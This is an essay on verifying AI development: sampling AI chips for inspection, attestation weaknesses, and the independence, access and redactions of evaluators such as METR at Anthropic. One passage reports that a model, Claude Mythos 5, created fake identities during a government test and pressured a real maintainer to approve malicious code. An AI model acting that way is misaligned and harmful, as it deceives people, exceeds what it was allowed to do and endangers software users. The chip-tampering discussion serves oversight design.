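An AI chip stays with the party under inspection, whereas voters in College Park could take their codes home. Hardware experts generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, including attestation. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that most such attacks leave. If tampering hid half of the 1,000 misused chips, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 299.

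A government might also persuade a chipmaker to make chips whose records can be switched off. Inspectors would find no damage, because the chips would have left the factory like that. Even honest manufacturers make mistakes, and Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. Software updates can't fix every flaw in a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

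#### Secrecy

The evidence about AI chips would stay on the trusted cluster to protect confidential models and code, and perhaps only a "pass" or "fail" would leave it. A few hundred checks might be enough, but only the few approved organisations could repeat them, so the public would have to decide whether to trust those organisations without being able to examine the evidence.

### Who should inspect

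None of these sources sets a minimum number of inspecting organisations, so the numbers given here are inferences from their arguments.

#### Rival states

Two rivals could inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that America was keeping to the same limits. Each government only has to trust its own inspectors, so an agreement between two states needs at least two inspectorates. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries might rely on these inspectorates too, because the United States and China would each have a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

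However, each data centre would have only one foreign inspectorate. A rival state's accusation, like that of a losing party's expert, needs proof to be convincing, and here the proof may be secret. Both states might also overlook something that suits them both, such as a loose definition of training. If they use the same make of chip, one hidden flaw could mislead both inspectorates.

Mutual inspection quickly becomes unwieldy as more states join. If ten states all inspected one another, there would be 90 sets of inspections. Few countries have the experts or the intelligence services to do the work well.

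#### An international body

Shavit proposes that an international consortium keep the chip directory and monitor factories for everyone, much as the IAEA conducts inspections for its members. This reasoning implies that one organisation is enough, provided it is honest and can inspect whatever its sample selects. Baker and colleagues add that a country may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal its secrets or sabotage its equipment.

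One organisation is also a single point of failure. An error in the directory would affect every inspection, and a director who gave in to pressure could silence all 232 inspectors. An international body might take longer to set up than inspections between two states, and it would have no spies to look for hidden chips. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, which suggests that the minimum is two verifiers, the international body and at least one state that can investigate on its own and is willing to report what it finds.

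#### Neutral technicians with shared equipment

The third option relies less on the inspectors' loyalty and more on their equipment. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* describes a procedure for checking that warheads are genuine without revealing their design. The host country makes a set of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to test. Suppose the host makes 20 detectors and rigs five. If the inspector picks ten at random to take home, there is a 1.6% chance that none of them is rigged. If the host rigs only one, that chance rises to 50%.

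Baker and colleagues propose something similar for the taps and sensors in AI data centres. Both sides would agree on one simple, published design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers in the trusted cluster, while the host would control what left the room. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national inspection office could hire citizens of other countries to interview staff.

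This arrangement needs at least three groups, because each side's own experts have to examine the equipment and someone has to operate it. Operators with no stake in the result would help, but their neutrality can't make up for bad equipment.

The main shared risk is that both sides depend on the same design. Using the same device everywhere reassures each side that the other hasn't added anything, but a flaw that both sets of experts miss would hide violations in both countries. An expert might also find a flaw and not report it, because a government that plans to cheat gains more from knowing about a weakness than from fixing it. Mutual examination therefore protects better against sabotage by the other side than against flaws that each side hopes to exploit. A second device with a different design would reduce this risk, though both sides would have to examine it too.

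#### More samples or more organisations

If two organisations each check their own random sample of 299 chips, the chance that both miss 1,000 misused chips is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. One organisation can do just as well by checking 598 chips, so the statistical benefit doesn't require a second organisation. The reason to have one is that it might speak up when the first stays silent, or notice something the first one's equipment can't detect.

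For people outside the two rival states, a reasonable minimum is an inspectorate from each rival and an international body. Each data centre would then be checked by the other state's inspectorate, which has a motive to find violations, and by the international body, which has less reason to invent them. All three organisations should draw their own samples and, where possible, use different equipment. At least one also needs access to good intelligence, because if they all sample from the same incomplete directory, they will miss the same hidden chips however well they sample.

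## Who can check AI models inside companies

An inspector could confirm that a company trained a model on permitted chips and still know almost nothing about how the model behaves. Outsiders can check which software some AI services run, but they need a company's permission to learn how an unreleased model performs or how fast the company's research is moving.

### Checking which software runs

When an iPhone can't handle a request to Apple's AI features by itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple announced in June 2024. Apple promises to use the request only to answer it and to keep nothing afterwards, and outsiders can test much of that promise.

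1. Apple adds a hash of each version of the server software to a transparency log.
2. Each server signs an attestation of the software it is running, using a key built into its hardware.
3. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers running software in the log can read it.
4. Apple publishes the logged software within 90 days, and researchers can run it on a Mac and look for flaws.

To spy on one customer, Apple would have to list the spying software in public, defeat its own hardware protections, or hide the spying in software that looked harmless.

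Apple gave some auditors and researchers early access, then opened the tools to everyone in October 2024 and offered up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. Its announcement didn't include the early auditors' findings. No outsider has to approve a new version before phones accept it, whereas Signal's app needs recent endorsements from three auditors.

Google had the security company NCC Group review its similar service, Private AI Compute. In 2025 NCC Group found that someone who studied the timing of traffic might sometimes be able to identify users, and that flaws in the attestation process could let an attacker disrupt the service. Google considered the timing problem low risk and said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that Google had tightly limited who could see users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. These designs protect people much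 better from a rogue employee than from the company that builds the hardware and writes the software.

These checks show which software a server runs, but not whether a model is safe. A server could run exactly the published software and still host a model that helps people write computer viruses. Evaluators still have to test the model, but attestation could help by proving that the model on a server is the one they tested.

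### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If each model helps build the next, a company could develop models faster than outsiders, or its own staff, can assess the dangers.

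Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list of the data, which includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

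Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it needed mainly to analyse the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer can grade. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many standard tests.

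| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times | Not given in the summary |

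The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, and the lowest figure, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. The published scores therefore make a doubling plausible but don't establish it. METR's judgment also rests on evidence the public can't see.

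METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but was much less sure of this. If the pace doubled, that guess implies other causes alone would have raised it by only about a fifth. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

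### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved and details of what might slow further progress.

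Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public doesn't know whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

METR's criticism of an earlier document shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic published a risk report, its own account of the dangers its models might pose. According to Brinsa, the report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave investors much the same message.

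The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was slightly below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true of that indicator, but it gave readers little sense of how close the figure was to 2.

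Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders who had only the public report could not have made the comparison that led to this criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

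### What one evaluator's word is worth

METR has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic, because it can't do this kind of work without access. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Its criticisms are therefore stronger evidence than its agreement.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

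In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with close personal ties to the people under audit would usually have to step aside.

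The November assessment, which came after Gyges wrote in September, is some evidence against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. His point about authority still holds, because METR could say that Anthropic had withheld evidence but couldn't publish that evidence or restore the check that Anthropic dropped. METR also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

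Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's findings. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both organisations relied on the same internal data. Agreeing was also not clearly against Anthropic's interest, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome rapid progress even when it alarms safety researchers.

A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's development had sped up and that the August report made the change look smaller than it was. The figure of "about twice" deserves much less confidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and its team was not unanimous. Another competent group might estimate 1.4 times from the same evidence, and nobody outside can currently find out whether it would.

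Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described a better standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies. The November assessment fell well short of this standard because of its redactions.

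### The case for secrecy

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company withholds some information because it could help people misuse AI, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also said it made the November redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up.

The last reason is partly about safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. If METR had published a technique that made research twice as fast, every competitor could have copied it. This is a strong argument for withholding details of methods, but a weaker one for withholding broad findings, such as whether anything is likely to slow progress soon, which would help the public more than a rival engineer.

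Each new evaluator is also another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two near-misses earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. If, for illustration, each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among three evaluators would be nearly 6%. Adding voters who check receipts doesn't create this risk.

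Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, however. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the trial behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where the report says otherwise, none removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The trial covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, a topic that probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

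A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's request is hard to answer with the arguments Anthropic has given, because a copy that stays confidential doesn't help competitors. Anthropic could still object that a committee might leak the copy. Members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to interpret the material, who would then act as a second evaluator.

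### A government that runs its own tests

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 and funds it. Its staff write their own tests and run them on companies' models, in some cases before release. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of one of Anthropic's models.

The institute uses a different source of evidence from METR's in November. Its staff can watch a model break into a practice computer network, so they don't have to rely on the company's figures. But the institute is not a regulator, so it usually needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and it doesn't certify models as safe. Its tests also can't show how a company divides its computing power or how fast the company's research is progressing.

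State testers can become involved in the incidents they are meant to report. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during one of the institute's tests and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have not found evidence of real-world harm. Both organisations were involved, so an outside review would be stronger evidence than either account.

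Political pressure is another danger. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that officials at the American government's AI testing centre report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government that wanted to make its country's companies look safe, or to punish one of them, could pressure such a centre without any company's involvement.

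### Who would appoint and pay the evaluators

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given American developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones, as factories in Gujarat did before researchers began assigning auditors at random.

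The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they select. It proposes a central organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that the company being evaluated would not also be the evaluator's customer.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how deeply auditors can look. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system with limited private information. A more demanding audit lasts months and includes internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. At the highest level, auditors check continuously and fully understand the company's systems, so they could detect a company actively trying to deceive them.

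METR's work at Anthropic included the interviews and much of the internal data of the months-long audit, but METR had no direct access to the unreleased models. The work was far from the highest level because METR depended on records that Anthropic chose to provide. Knowing which level an audit reached helps a reader judge how much deception it could have missed, but the levels don't settle who should hire the auditor.

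Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Until that changes, she would have outsiders investigate and publish evidence instead of certifying that a company has met a standard. A government could pay for open-ended investigations now and also require audits of the few claims that are already precise, such as those about who can copy a model's weights.

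The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent evaluators assess models that could pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable. The company appoints the evaluator and gives a full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. Companies also promise not to retaliate against outside researchers who test released models and publish their findings, if the researchers follow certain rules.

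According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

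The payment rule prevents the crudest bribes by giving the evaluator the same fee whatever the result, but the evaluator can still lose next year's contract, which is the more important incentive. The duty to report is more valuable than the payment rule because the company could not stop a warning from reaching the government.

Hashim and colleagues describe three other proposals before the US Congress, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. MONITOR would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, while FRONTIER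 would set no binding federal safety standards.

The table compares the arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference from how the arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who could disagree in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free AI use from companies | METR, but without the redacted evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | The institute, probably within limits set by government |
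| EU code of practice | The company | Probably the company | Outside researchers who test released models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the company, from a register | The company, if it wishes | Probably whoever the contract allows |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Probably taxpayers | Probably the agency, not individual evaluators |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Depends on the regulator's rules, probably | Probably companies, unless the rules forbid it | Probably the verification organisations, if their terms allow it |

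The SAFE AI Act would probably give evaluators the most access, because companies would have to admit them. But most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force, and a public servant who disagreed with the agency might have to resign before saying so. The independent organisations in the other two bills could be freer to speak, but only if the rules protect them from companies that dislike the results. None of the arrangements in the table clearly gives a second organisation the right to read the same material as the first and contradict it in public.

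The terms of the contract matter as much as the evaluator's character. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, a lighter one covering another part of the August risk report. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact anything. But readers can't tell how many reviews a company has vetoed, so a review published under such terms is weaker evidence than the same review under METR's November terms.

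### How many evaluators, and which ones

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't depend on a company they evaluate or own shares in it. But the three organisations have different specialities, so there may be only one of them checking a given claim, and the public would still have to rely on that evaluator's word.

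Evaluators can also overlap in ways that a list of names doesn't show. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These links spread scarce expertise, but if METR and both public bodies approved a model, all three might be relying on the same method.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what additional evaluators contribute. Suppose a company has a serious problem, and one evaluator chosen by the company can miss it for any of these unrelated reasons:

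- The company's data are incomplete or misleading (15%).
- The evaluator finds the problem but plays it down to keep its access or income (10%).
- The evaluator misjudges the evidence (15%).

The chance of avoiding all three is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 65%, so a single evaluator misses the problem 35% of the time. The table shows the results with additional evaluators.

| Evaluators | Chance that all of them miss the problem |
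|---|---|
| One, chosen by the company and using its data | 35% |
| Two of the same kind who also make the same misjudgments | 35% |
| Two of the same kind who judge the evidence separately | 25% |
| Three of the same kind who judge the evidence separately | 24% |
| One of that kind, plus one that doesn't depend on the company but uses its data | 18% |
| One of that kind, plus one that doesn't depend on the company and gathers its own data | 10% |
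| The last pair, plus a third that doesn't depend on the company but uses its data | 5% |

A second evaluator with the same client and the same data is worth having if it judges independently, but a third adds almost nothing. An evaluator with its own income and its own evidence reduces the risk far more. These figures understate the risk for government evaluators because they leave out political pressure.

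A government is the obvious candidate for gathering separate evidence. It can test the models itself, and a law could let it demand records and question staff, with penalties for not complying. It can also protect secrets at least as well as a small nonprofit, though not perfectly. But ministers may want a particular answer, so the government shouldn't be the only body that can report findings.

A rival company would have the best technical knowledge and a strong motive to find exaggerated safety claims, but also the strongest motive to copy whatever it saw. Cotra also notes that competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information. A rival could more safely nominate an expert from outside the industry, as a political party might name an expert to check an election. Even then, companies might prefer not to expose a weakness they all share.

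Someone appointed by consumer groups or other civil-society organisations would have little reason to protect the company or the government. They might lack the skills to analyse training data and might raise more false alarms. But with technical support, they could read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether the published conclusions followed from it, without revealing the details.

None of these sources sets a minimum number of evaluators, so any figure is an inference. For the most important claims about a company's most advanced models, a reasonable minimum is three: a specialist group that the company neither chooses nor pays, a government body that runs its own tests, and a civil-society appointee. Each needs the right to publish a disagreement and to say when the company has withheld something. At least two need to see the same unredacted evidence, so that one can tell the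 public if the other has misread it.
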